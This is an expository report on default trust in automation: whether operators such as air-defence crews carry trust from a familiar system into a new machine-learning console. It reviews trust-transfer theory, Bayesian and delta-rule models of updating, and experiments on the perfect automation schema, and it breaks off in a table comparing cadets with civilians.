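# Default trust in automation: whether operators carry trust from familiar systems into a new AI system

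## What default trust is and how it differs from reliance

Default trust in automation is the trust a person has in an automated system before seeing any evidence about that system. It comes from the person's general attitude to machines and experience with other ones. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, trace research on trust in automation to the 1980s, when it dealt mostly with military, aviation, banking and manufacturing systems. The research has since grown to cover offices, cars and AI. The practical worry throughout has been that people rely on machines that are failing and reject machines that would help them.

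An air-defence operator might qualify on a system like the US Army's Patriot and then move to a new one. The new console looks much the same, with a radar picture on which every aircraft carries a label such as "friendly", "hostile" or "unknown". The old system assigned labels by fixed rules about speed, height and transponder replies. The new one uses machine learning, so its designers trained it on recorded examples instead of writing out the rules. The operator has not yet seen it label anything, but must decide on the first shift how carefully to check its labels.

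Operators moving to a new system may carry over trust from the old console, as an expectation that the new labels will be right. They may also carry over knowledge of how the old system worked, for instance that it mislabeled aircraft with a broken transponder. The new system may not make that error, and could instead go wrong on aircraft unlike those in its training examples. Operators may also keep habits of use, such as confirming a label within a few seconds and looking at the raw radar return only when two tracks cross. Any one of these can change without the others. One operator reads that the new system works differently and corrects the knowledge but keeps the habit. Another distrusts the new labels but goes on confirming them at the old pace because the sequence has become automatic. A supervisor watching them would see the same quick confirmations from both.

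### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

Most of the field uses the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), where trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See connect the two with a model borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the automation shape an attitude, the attitude inclines the person towards an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and other factors can still prevent reliance. Operators who trust a system and mean to use it may have no time to engage it, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves.

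A rival definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, reconciles the two by treating the intention as the attitude weighed against perceived risk. The air-defence operator may think equally well of the labels during an exercise and on a night with airliners in range, yet be far less willing to act on them that night. The attitude is the more useful notion for studying what carries over between systems, because it separates a changed opinion of the machine from a changed estimate of the danger. Experimenters still need to consider the danger, because trust is effectively meaningless when no bad consequence is possible, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021). This is a reason for caution about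 laboratory tasks in which a wrong answer has no consequences for the student.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. They use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Default trust can be well calibrated, by luck or because the new system does resemble the old one, but it has no resolution between systems that look alike. If two consoles look the same and come from the same maker, an operator who knows nothing else about them will trust them equally, even if one labels 95% of aircraft correctly and the other 70%.

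When trust does not match reliability, people may over-rely on a system or refuse to use it. Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice, including following it when it is wrong and missing problems it does not flag. Li and colleagues describe people who accept a recommendation instead of searching carefully and pass over information that contradicts it. Lee and See's example of over-reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that would have improved a decision. In Shoshana Zuboff's field research, published in 1988, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit. The mill fits the term only loosely, because a controller acts rather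 than advises. Both terms describe what people do without explaining why. The ship's officers may have trusted the navigation system greatly, or they may never have thought about it.

### Where experience with other systems fits

Default trust is not a settled term in the research, and related terms overlap. Here, initial trust means a person's trust in a particular system before using it, including the effect of anything they have heard or read about it. Default trust is the part of initial trust that would remain without that information. If an instructor tells the air-defence operator that the new system labelled 98 of 100 aircraft correctly in trials, the operator's initial trust may rise, but their default trust does not change.

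Researchers most often start from a 2015 survey paper by Hoff and Bashir, which divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the type of system, the difficulty of the task, and the person's mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from experience and knowledge, and it has two parts: *initial learned trust*, which exists before the person uses the system, and *dynamic learned trust*, which develops during use. Borg (2024), in *Trust Calibration in IDEs*, applies the scheme to AI tools that rewrite programmers' code, and lists experience with similar systems, brand reputation and technical understanding under initial learned trust.

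The operator's years on the old console therefore belong to the learned layer, even though they affect trust before the operator has any experience with the new one. Some summaries of the scheme leave out experience with other systems. For example, *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a joint group of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, describes learned trust as past experience with the specific system. It also says that people initially trust a system more if it has a good reputation and less if they are experts in the task it has taken over, so an experienced operator could start with less trust than a recruit. In this report, default trust includes all of the dispositional layer and the part of initial learned trust that comes from other systems.

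Even some researchers who use these layers criticize them. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, object that Hoff and Bashir draw no clear line between situational and learned trust, and that researchers use the two terms interchangeably. They prefer to separate expectations, which a person has before use, from calibration, which happens through use. *More Than a Feeling*, a 2021 study of trust in robots, keeps three layers but drops situational trust and splits learned trust into initial and dynamic. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, divide trust into four successive stages: dispositional, initial, ongoing and post-task. All of these schemes still place a boundary at first use, which is the one that matters for default trust.

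In June 2020, Cui and colleagues asked 206 Japanese drivers how much they trusted nine car brands and how much they would trust a fully self-driving car from each. No such car was on sale, so the drivers had only indirect grounds for their answers. Trust in the brand strongly predicted trust in the hypothetical car, with a standardised coefficient of 0.65 (0 means no relation and values near 1 a very close one). Part of this figure may reflect the method, since each driver rated the brand and its hypothetical car one after the other. *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2020), another survey, measured the dispositional and initial learned layers together and found that dispositional variables predicted trust better. Its participants' knowledge came from sources such as news reports of accidents, so the result could well be different for an operator with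 a thousand hours on a similar machine.

Initial trust appears to outlast the first encounter. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment by Merritt and Ilgen with an automatic weapons detector, in which people who initially trusted the detector more also used it more and trusted it more afterwards. But trust also changes with use. Walker and colleagues recount an on-road study in which 15 drivers, new to adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car in front), drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. All of them had read the relevant pages of the owner's manual beforehand, so their trust before the first drive was already initial trust, not default trust alone. Walker and colleagues add that experience is better measured by the number of distinct situations encountered than by hours or kilometres.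 By that measure, an operator who has spent a long career working uneventful shifts on one air-defence system may have little experience with it.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe trust directly. Kohn and colleagues found thirty measures of it in the research literature and sorted them into questionnaires, behaviour, and bodily signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. The most frequently used published questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist from 2000 by Jian and colleagues, which researchers usually give after a block of trials or at the very end. Researchers use scales they made up themselves even more often, and these are often a single question about how much the participant trusts the system. They give a six-item scale by Merritt and Ilgen both before and after the experiment, and the difference between the two scores shows how using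 the system changed participants' trust. The first score bears on default trust, provided that participants have not yet heard anything about how well the system performs.

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement with the aid. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a 2019 study, defined *compliance* as the share of bags flagged by the aid that the participant rejected. It defined *reliance*, more narrowly than usual, as the share of bags cleared by the aid that the participant also cleared. Because a screener who spots a knife unaided also counts as complying, many experimenters ask for a decision before and after showing the advice, and count how often people switch when the aid contradicts them. Monitoring also provides evidence of trust, since people who trust a system tend to check its output less and step in less often.

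People's reported trust in automation often doesn't match how much they rely on it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one study, by Yu and colleagues, that found a strong relationship between the two, and others that did not. Schmitt and colleagues gave people a conversational bot to help with reading-comprehension questions, and found a large enough gap between what participants reported and what they did to name it the "trust reliance paradox". In another 2024 experiment, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation grew more reliable for one group and less reliable for the other. Participants' use of its advice changed to match, but their trust ratings did not. An earlier experiment had found that ratings did change. The main difference was that participants in the later one answered before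 they saw the advice, which may have changed how they judged it. The way researchers measure reliance may therefore affect trust itself. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, directly compared showing AI advice at once with showing it after a first decision. The procedure had no direct effect on reported trust, though it did interact with explanations and with people's knowledge of the subject. They also concluded that reported trust and reliance are distinct and should be evaluated separately.

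Some of the disagreement follows from the definitions, since trust is only one cause of reliance. Hobbs and colleagues note that an operator under very heavy workload is likely to rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it. Kohn and colleagues describe an account in which people hand over a task when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves, so someone with a modest opinion of the machine can still use it heavily. A general readiness to trust automation also need not produce careless use. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

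Questionnaires and reliance decisions are both imperfect measures of trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that many questionnaires mix items about attitude with items about intention, and that two people can both decide to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it is trustworthy. Faulty recall also distorts ratings, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, an October 2025 review.

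Default trust is even harder to measure, because before first use there is no behaviour to observe. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) favours behavioural measures for practical settings but notes that they may provide no information without interaction. A researcher must either ask people to rate their trust or infer it from their first decision with the system, and in the air-defence case that decision would also reflect workload, orders and habit. There is some reason to give ratings weight in such a case. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) reports that trust and reliance generally rise together, and cites work by Sanders and colleagues in which the relationship was stronger for more complex combat systems and in more novel situations.

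## Models of how trust carries over from one system to the next

Part of an operator's default trust in a new console may come from trust transfer, a change in trust in one system caused by experience with another. Researchers studied the idea in people and businesses before they applied it to machines. Stewart and Malaga (2003), in *Effects of Web-Based Groupings on Trust Transfer*, describe it as occurring when beliefs about the trustworthiness of one person, group or organization affect beliefs about another because the two seem to be associated. Since the association only has to be perceived, an operator might carry trust from one console to another by the same maker without knowing that the two run unrelated software.

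### Trust transfer theory

In *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, Stewart (2003) developed trust transfer theory to explain how shoppers judge online businesses that are new to them. Stewart argued that a link from a trusted website can pass trust to an unknown one if the shopper thinks the two organizations are similar and deal with each other. Trust can also come from an institution, as when confidence in traditional shops carries over to a business that sells online. Stewart also found that shoppers who trusted a website more were more inclined to buy from it.

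All three routes have a rough equivalent in air defence. The new console may look like the old one, it may exchange data with systems the operator already uses, and the same army has approved both. The comparison is limited, though, because Stewart and Malaga count competence, reliability, honesty and benevolence among the beliefs that transfer, and only the first two apply easily to a radar console.

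Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, apply the theory to AI systems that produce text and images. They suggest that trust in these systems comes from three kinds of familiar technology: infrastructure such as the internet, devices such as phones, and applications such as search engines. Someone who has relied on a search engine for years may therefore trust a chatbot before using it. Sun and colleagues surveyed 1,546 people and then another 1,426 in China and the United States to build and check a questionnaire about trust in AI. They assumed that trust carries over and did not test whether trust in search engines raises trust in chatbots.

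The theory predicts that trust will carry over between systems that seem related, but not how much or how quickly the effect should fade once the person starts using the new system.

### A Bayesian illustration

A Bayesian model supplies both. A person starts with a belief, called a prior, and revises it as evidence comes in. A firmly held belief takes more evidence to shift. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

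Suppose the air-defence operator saw the old console label 196 of 200 aircraft correctly. The operator thinks the new console resembles the old one to a degree *s*, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (effectively the same system), and counts each use of the old console as a fraction *s* of a use of the new one. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate, then represents the operator's belief about the new console's reliability:

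prior = Beta(1 + 196*s*, 1 + 4*s*)

The two numbers in brackets work like running counts of correct and wrong labels. The extra 1 in each means that an operator with no relevant experience considers every reliability from 0 to 100% equally likely. The expected reliability is the first number divided by the sum of both, or (1 + 196*s*) / (2 + 200*s*). Each correct label from the new console adds 1 to the first number, and each wrong label adds 1 to the second.

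Suppose the new console is right only 80% of the time. After *n* uses, the operator's estimate will average (1 + 196*s* + 0.8*n*) / (2 + 200*s* + *n*). Setting this equal to 0.85 and solving for *n* gives the number of uses it takes for the estimate to come within five percentage points of the true rate.

| Perceived similarity *s* | Old record counts as | Expected reliability before first use | Estimate if the first label is wrong | Uses until the estimate falls to 0.85 |
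|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 uses | 0.50 | 0.33 | Starts below 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 20 uses | 0.94 | 0.90 | About 38 |
| 1 | 200 uses | 0.98 | 0.97 | About 506 |

Strong carry-over delays correction. An operator who sees the consoles as identical takes about 13 times as long to reach an estimate of 0.85 as one who sees only a slight resemblance, even though their first-day estimates differ by four percentage points. A questionnaire given before first use would hardly distinguish them, because it measures how reliable they expect the console to be, not how much evidence it would take to change their minds.

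Carrying trust over helps when the new system is reliable enough to justify it. If the new console were also right 98% of the time, an operator who ignored the old record would need about 30 uses just to reach an estimate of 0.95, and might waste effort checking correct labels in the meantime. The example also assumes that the operator finds out whether each label was correct. An operator who never learns what most of the aircraft were has few chances to revise the estimate, so it could take years to accumulate 506 uses with known outcomes.

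### Trust that varies with the task

With a single value of *s*, the new console is equally similar to the old one for every kind of aircraft. But an operator might reasonably expect it to handle airliners as well as the old one did and have doubts about small drones. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2018) studies this kind of variation in transfer between the tasks of one machine. Later experiments deal with transfer between devices or vehicles.

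The 32 participants, whose average age was 24, were recruited on a university campus. In one experiment, a real household robot with an arm picked up objects and moved around a laboratory furnished like a studio flat. In the other, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a simulated self-driving car as it parked or drove through junctions and roundabouts. Each experiment had 12 tasks, which participants sorted by type and difficulty. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they trusted the machine to do three of the tasks. After watching it either succeed or fail at two other tasks of the same type and difficulty, they rated the original three again. The failures were mild. For example, the robot's arm missed the object, or the car drove off the road and stopped.

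Trust transferred more between similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, participants' trust in the robot for an unseen task differed from their trust for the demonstrated task by an average of 0.28 points when the tasks were of the same type and 1.78 points when they were of different types. The driving experiment showed the same pattern.

Watching a robot perform some tasks also changed participants' trust in its ability to do tasks they had not seen. The change was larger for tasks of the same type, but trust in other tasks changed too. For example, watching a robot fail to pick up a cup slightly lowered trust in its ability to cross a room. One participant distrusted the robot with a task because the task was "highly similar to the last two failed tasks".

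Transfer was also asymmetric. Participants who saw the machine succeed at a hard task trusted it with easier ones, but seeing it succeed at an easy task raised their trust in harder ones much less. In the driving experiment, trust in the demonstrated task differed by 1.25 points from trust in an easier task and by 2.43 points from trust in a harder one. After failures, distrust seemed to transfer more readily to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant.

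Participants with self-reported experience of robots gave higher trust ratings at the start, although the relationship was weak. One participant, asked to explain their ratings, described first giving the robot "the benefit of the doubt" after seeing a similar robot do the task some of the time. Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the robot had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks that resembled what the participant had just watched, but only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different type. Asking operators how much they trust the new console could therefore miss doubts about particular kinds of aircraft.

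Soh and colleagues went on to build models in which trust is a function of the task instead of one number for the whole machine. The input is a short description, such as "Pick and place a glass cup". The researchers converted each word into a standard list of 50 numbers, in which words with related meanings have similar lists, and averaged them. The model learns to compress the result, so that each task becomes a point in a small "psychological task space". In the version based on a Gaussian process (a statistical method for learning an unknown function from a few observations) this space has three dimensions, and the similarity of two tasks *x* and *x′* is

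*k*(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−(*x* − *x′*)ᵀ **M** (*x* − *x′*))

where **M** is a learned table of weights that determines which differences between tasks matter. Similarity is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as they move apart. When the robot succeeds at one task, Bayes' rule raises its expected performance on that task and, by smaller amounts, on tasks further away. Similarity here does the same job as *s* in the worked example, but it has a separate value for every pair of tasks and the model learns it from people's ratings.

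This measure is symmetrical, so it cannot by itself explain why trust transfers more readily to easier tasks. Soh and colleagues tried two remedies, and the more successful one started the model with imaginary good and bad experiences. These stand for what an average person brings to the study, much as the operator in the worked example brings 196 correct labels and 4 wrong ones.

The researchers also built a neural network that learns how trust changes without assuming Bayes' rule, and a hybrid that adds a neural correction to the Bayesian update. They tested all the models on participants whose ratings they had not used for training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hybrid's average error was 0.158 for the household robot and 0.172 for the car, compared with 0.182 and 0.208 for a model that kept a single trust score for the whole machine. The neural correction was sometimes large when the Bayesian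 update was close to zero, but removing the Bayesian part made predictions worse. This suggests that people's trust only partly follows Bayes' rule.

The models' predictions depend heavily on how the tasks are described. After a robot had steered around obstacles and failed to pick up a lemon, one model gave sensible predictions: trust of 0.86 that the robot could go to the table and 0.61 that it could pick up a banana. But it also predicted trust of 0.83 that the robot could "Navigate to the moon", because the words resemble those for crossing a room.

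Participants saw only two demonstrations, risked nothing and reported their trust instead of acting on it. Soh and colleagues list transfer to "a new, but similar robot" as a question for future work, so applying their findings to a change of console is an extrapolation. It is plausible if operators judge how similar two consoles are in the same way these participants judged how similar two tasks were.

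### How people depart from Bayesian updating

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every use of an automated aid. Their 75 participants, mostly young adults, studied a series of pictures and later had to pick out the ones they had seen. On each of 40 trials, a participant chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. The aid was correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

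A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points out of 100 on average, while a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. Bayesian updating would also produce this asymmetry, though researchers often cite it as a bias. In the Beta model, if someone expects a system to be right 75% of the time, an error moves their estimate three times as far as a success does, which is similar to the ratio in the experiment.

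Participants' trust in the aid depended on more than the aid's record. Trust fell 5.0 points when they abandoned a correct answer to follow a wrong recommendation, but only 3.7 when they ignored the wrong recommendation and were right. A correct recommendation raised trust more among participants who had first chosen wrongly than among those who had already chosen correctly. An air defence operator who catches a wrong label in time might reduce their trust in the console too little, although the error is as much evidence about its reliability as one they miss.

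Participants' trust in the aid after the 40 trials was also still related to their general attitudes toward machines. If two participants used equally reliable aids, the one who had scored 10 points higher on a questionnaire about trusting machines in general would end up trusting the aid about 4.5 points more. This is some evidence that default trust lasts beyond first use, but the experiment took only about half an hour.

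People also give recent events more weight than a simple Bayesian count would. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed experiments in which Australian undergraduates classified ships on a map with an automated aid. The researchers kept data from 240 of the 260 students. After each ship, the students estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be correct. For most groups, the aid's reliability changed partway through without warning. The students' estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The aid's latest answer had a large effect on these estimates. The Beta model cannot produce this effect because it gives the first use and the latest equal weight.

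One alternative that Strickland and colleagues consider is the delta rule, which moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

Suppose each use moves the operator's trust estimate a fraction *α* of the way towards the latest outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *α* is 0.1, only about 12% of the starting estimate's influence remains after 20 uses. Mathematical models of trust have long had a similar form. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Lee and Moray modelled trust in a simulated juice-pasteurizing plant as a combination of trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance and any faults. Gao and Lee later added the operator's self-confidence, and made the preference for automation equal to trust minus self-confidence. These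 equations describe how trust changes from one trial to the next, but they need a starting value and do not explain where it comes from.

People may instead leave their estimate alone until it seems clearly wrong, then change it abruptly. Strickland and colleagues call this the "if it ain't broke" model. Under this model, an operator could see several errors with no change in trust, then lose most of it at once.

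Several experiments suggest that trust recovers poorly after an unreliable start. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had people judge the main colour of an image across 300 trials with the help of an automated aid. Trust fell as the aid's reliability dropped from 100% to 50%, but it also fell in a group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. Trust rose only when the aid started at 70% and improved.

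Two follow-ups by members of the same team complicate this result. In the 80-person experiment described earlier, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, trust stayed flat and the two groups did not differ, so an unreliable start did no measurable harm. Participants there never learned whether their answers were right. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told another 80 people the correct answer after every trial. Those who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout than those who began with the poor one, even as the reliable aid's accuracy fell to chance. The colour task is close to guesswork, since the images were 51% one colour and 49% the other. The three experiments also found different patterns, and the only finding common to all three is that trust can fail to follow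 large changes in reliability.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway while they could watch videos. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust immediately fell by about a third, whether the swerves came early or late in the drive, then recovered fully but more slowly. These failures were brief and obvious, and the drivers had already seen the automation work, whereas participants who started with a 50% reliable aid had no earlier good experience with it. If good experience with one system can protect trust in another, an operator whose old system worked well might regain trust after a new system's early errors, as these drivers did.

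Averages like these can hide large differences between people. Strickland and colleagues note that an earlier Bayesian model described some participants' estimates reasonably well, while others changed their minds faster than it predicted. Other researchers found three types of people, based on how their trust in an automated threat detector changed. Those they call "disbelievers" were the least likely to follow its recommendations blindly. An old system's good record may do little to raise disbelievers' trust in a new one. A model based on personal characteristics predicted a person's type correctly about 70% of the time.

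### What the models predict for an operator changing systems

The models make different predictions about an operator who moves from a reliable console to a less reliable one.

| Model | Trust before first use | What happens as errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| Trust transfer theory | Higher if the operator trusted the old console and the two seem related | No specific prediction |
| Bayesian counting | Close to the old console's record, even if the similarity is slight | Trust falls slowly, and more slowly after a longer record on the old console |
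| Task-based trust (Soh and colleagues) | Different for each kind of aircraft, and higher for those that seem easy | Trust falls most for aircraft like the mislabelled ones |
| Delta rule | Taken as given | Trust falls quickly, however long the old record |
| "If it ain't broke" | Taken as given | Trust stays the same, then drops suddenly |

The predictions of Bayesian counting and the delta rule differ most for experienced operators. For example, two operators might both consider the old and new consoles identical and have seen the old one label 98% of aircraft correctly, one over 200 uses and the other over 2,000. If the new console labels 80% correctly, the Bayesian model predicts that the first operator's estimate will fall to 0.85 after about 506 uses and the second's after nearly 5,200. Under a delta rule with *α* at 0.1, both estimates reach 0.85 after about 12 uses.

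The strong effect of recent events in the ship-classification experiments favours something like the delta rule. The lasting effect of a good or bad start in Holland and Neyedli's experiment is hard to reconcile with a delta rule that updates trust this quickly. Participants in all these experiments were new to the automation and used it for a few hundred trials at most, so the results don't show whether years on an old system make trust in its replacement harder to correct.

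## Experiments on how far people trust an unfamiliar system at the start

Experiments disagree on whether people start out expecting too much of machines. Many researchers think they do. Hobbs and colleagues, writing about space systems in 2022, treat it as settled that people first assume automation is perfect and then quickly lose trust after any error. The experiments behind this claim are more than twenty years old, and several later ones found the opposite. If the claim is right, the air-defence operator would start with high trust in the new console even without years on the old one.

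### The perfect automation schema

The claim comes largely from Mary Dzindolet and colleagues at Cameron University, who worked with the US Army Research Laboratory. They showed students photographs of terrain at the Fort Sill army base and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes a version with about 200 pictures, each shown for three-quarters of a second. About half contained a soldier. An automated "contrast detector" showed its own answer, a red circle for "present" or a green one for "absent". The task is a much simpler version of working with a console that labels aircraft.

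*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with this kind of task. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted.

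In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues compared reliance on automated aids with reliance on other people in three experiments with nearly 275 students. Students expected more of an automated aid than of a human one, but after errors they were less willing to rely on the machine than on the person. The proposed explanation is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines hardly ever err, together with a sharp loss of trust when they do. A machine's error contradicts that expectation, while a human's error is less surprising because people know that humans make mistakes.

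High expectations alone would not produce this reversal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student expects the machine to be right 95% of the time and a person 80%, and that each belief carries the weight of ten past uses. If each then makes one error, the Beta model from the previous section lowers the estimates to 86% and 73%. The estimate for the machine falls slightly more but stays well above the estimate for the person. Trust in the machine would fall below trust in the person only if people also treated a machine's error as stronger evidence of unreliability than a person's.

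Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, wrote a questionnaire that measures the schema's two parts separately. (Other researchers usually credit it to Stephanie Merritt, a member of the team.) One scale covers high expectations and the other "all-or-none thinking", roughly the belief that a machine either works or is useless. In two studies, people filled in the questionnaire, used imperfect aids and reported their trust. The two scores were only weakly related, and only all-or-none thinking predicted a loss of trust after errors, which makes it doubtful that the schema is a single belief.

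Three later studies found that only high expectations were associated with higher trust. Two used a simulated robot, and the third asked F-16 pilots to rate a system that stops their aircraft from hitting the ground. Their finding is compatible with the 2015 result, which concerned how much trust people lose rather than how much they have. In 2022, Gibson, Capiola and colleagues noted that answers to questions on the same scale of the questionnaire agreed poorly with each other. Their more consistent version was no better at predicting whether people found a system trustworthy or intended to rely on it.

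### Students who preferred their own judgement

In experiments from the 1990s, people turned down help from machines that outperformed them. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Moes and others in which students learned that an aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials, but 67% still chose to ignore its decisions. In a 1996 study by Riley, students preferred manual to automated control even when manual control was clearly not the best strategy.

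Dzindolet's team found the same in 1999 with the soldier pictures. Students gave their own answer to each picture before seeing the aid's. At the end, the experimenters offered them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. The students chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's. Among those who had learned that the aid had performed far better, 81% chose their own.

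These results are more compatible with high initial trust than they first seem, because the students were comparing the aid with themselves, whereas the perfect automation schema concerns how an aid compares with another person. A student can consistently think that a machine is better than a fellow student but worse than themselves. In one of the 1999 experiments, 23% of participants said they chose as they did because they trusted the aid less than themselves. The reluctance also isn't specific to machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person, and participants underused both.

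The timing of the aid's advice may matter too. In another experiment, students saw the aid's verdict before answering. They were wrong on 27% of the pictures that the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right, and Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that over-reliance was now the more common mistake. The figures only weakly support this, since anyone who gives an aid any weight will do worse when it is wrong. The two experiments also measured different things, as this one measured the influence of advice on each picture and the earlier one measured a single choice at the end.

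None of these experiments isolates default trust, because students who saw the verdict first knew the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the others chose after 200 trials. However, some evidence suggests that an early decision can last. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurizing plant, some participants tended to prefer manual control and others automation. Once they had assigned part of the plant to either, they rarely changed it during that session, even after a failure.

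### AI, conventional software and human experts

Between November 2020 and April 2021, psychologists in Berlin ran three online experiments to see whether the schema extends to AI. They told each participant that advice would come from an AI, a decision-support system or an experienced colleague. They described the AI as having learned from data using neural networks and the decision-support system as following a fixed algorithm, which is essentially the difference between the air-defence operator's new and old consoles. They described every adviser as more than 90% reliable.

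The participants, whose average age was about 33, each made ten decisions. One group considered loan applications from fictional people. The second estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was bright enough to suggest cancer, and the third estimated how much of a picture of a chemical container was orange, which stood for reactive material. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for someone with large debts and no job. At the end, the participants rated their trust from 0 to 100.

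| Task | Participants | Trust in human colleague | Trust in AI | Trust in decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 281 | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| Simulated X-rays | 268 | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical containers | 274 | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

People trusted the human most in every task and hardly distinguished between the two kinds of software. Because the experimenters gave all the advisers the same stated reliability and the same record, the human's advantage probably reflects default trust, even though participants rated the advisers after using them. An error clearly lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical tasks. In the loan task, trust fell from 81.5 to 77.7, just short of statistical significance. Participants also forgave the software about as readily as the human, so neither part of the perfect automation schema appeared.

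The experimenters excluded 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, because they could not tell whether these people had been inattentive or too trusting. This may have removed some of the most trusting participants. In the loan task, people followed the advice of all three advisers about equally closely, although they said they trusted the human more. When asked who should assess their own loan application, they preferred either kind of software to a human.

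Unlike in the older experiments, the human in Berlin was an expert. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) used another simulated X-ray task to test whether this mattered. It presented the adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The adviser performed perfectly, then made errors, then performed perfectly again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust fell after the errors and recovered afterwards, with no difference in forgiveness between the advisers. Whether trust in a machine seems high or low can therefore depend on the person it is compared with. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, a glossary entry by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, uses that name for consistently lower trust in AI than in human experts.

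Professionals don't always show this pattern. In an experiment reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians received correct diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist, and they rated the quality of the advice labelled as AI higher. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. They could check each piece of advice against the X-ray, so general attitudes may have affected their ratings less than they affect people's guesses about how reliable an unfamiliar system is.

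### Cadets compared with civilians

*Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) is the only one of these comparisons that includes a military group alongside civilians. Pak and colleagues surveyed just under 150 people: cadets at the US Military Academy with an average age of 19.5, civilian students of about the same age, and older adults with an average age of 70.5. Each participant read 16 short stories about consumer technology, such as a weather radio, automatic bill payment, a GPS navigator or a pacemaker. The device worked well in half of the stories and failed in the other half. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far the person in the story should trust the device.

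Overall, cadets were no more trusting than students, although the researchers had expected them to be because of their training and discipline. The two groups also scored almost identically on a general questionnaire about complacency towards automation. Differences between the groups appeared only when the researchers separated the stories by type.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | Cadets | Students | Older adults |
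|---|---|---|---|
| Device works well | 4.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
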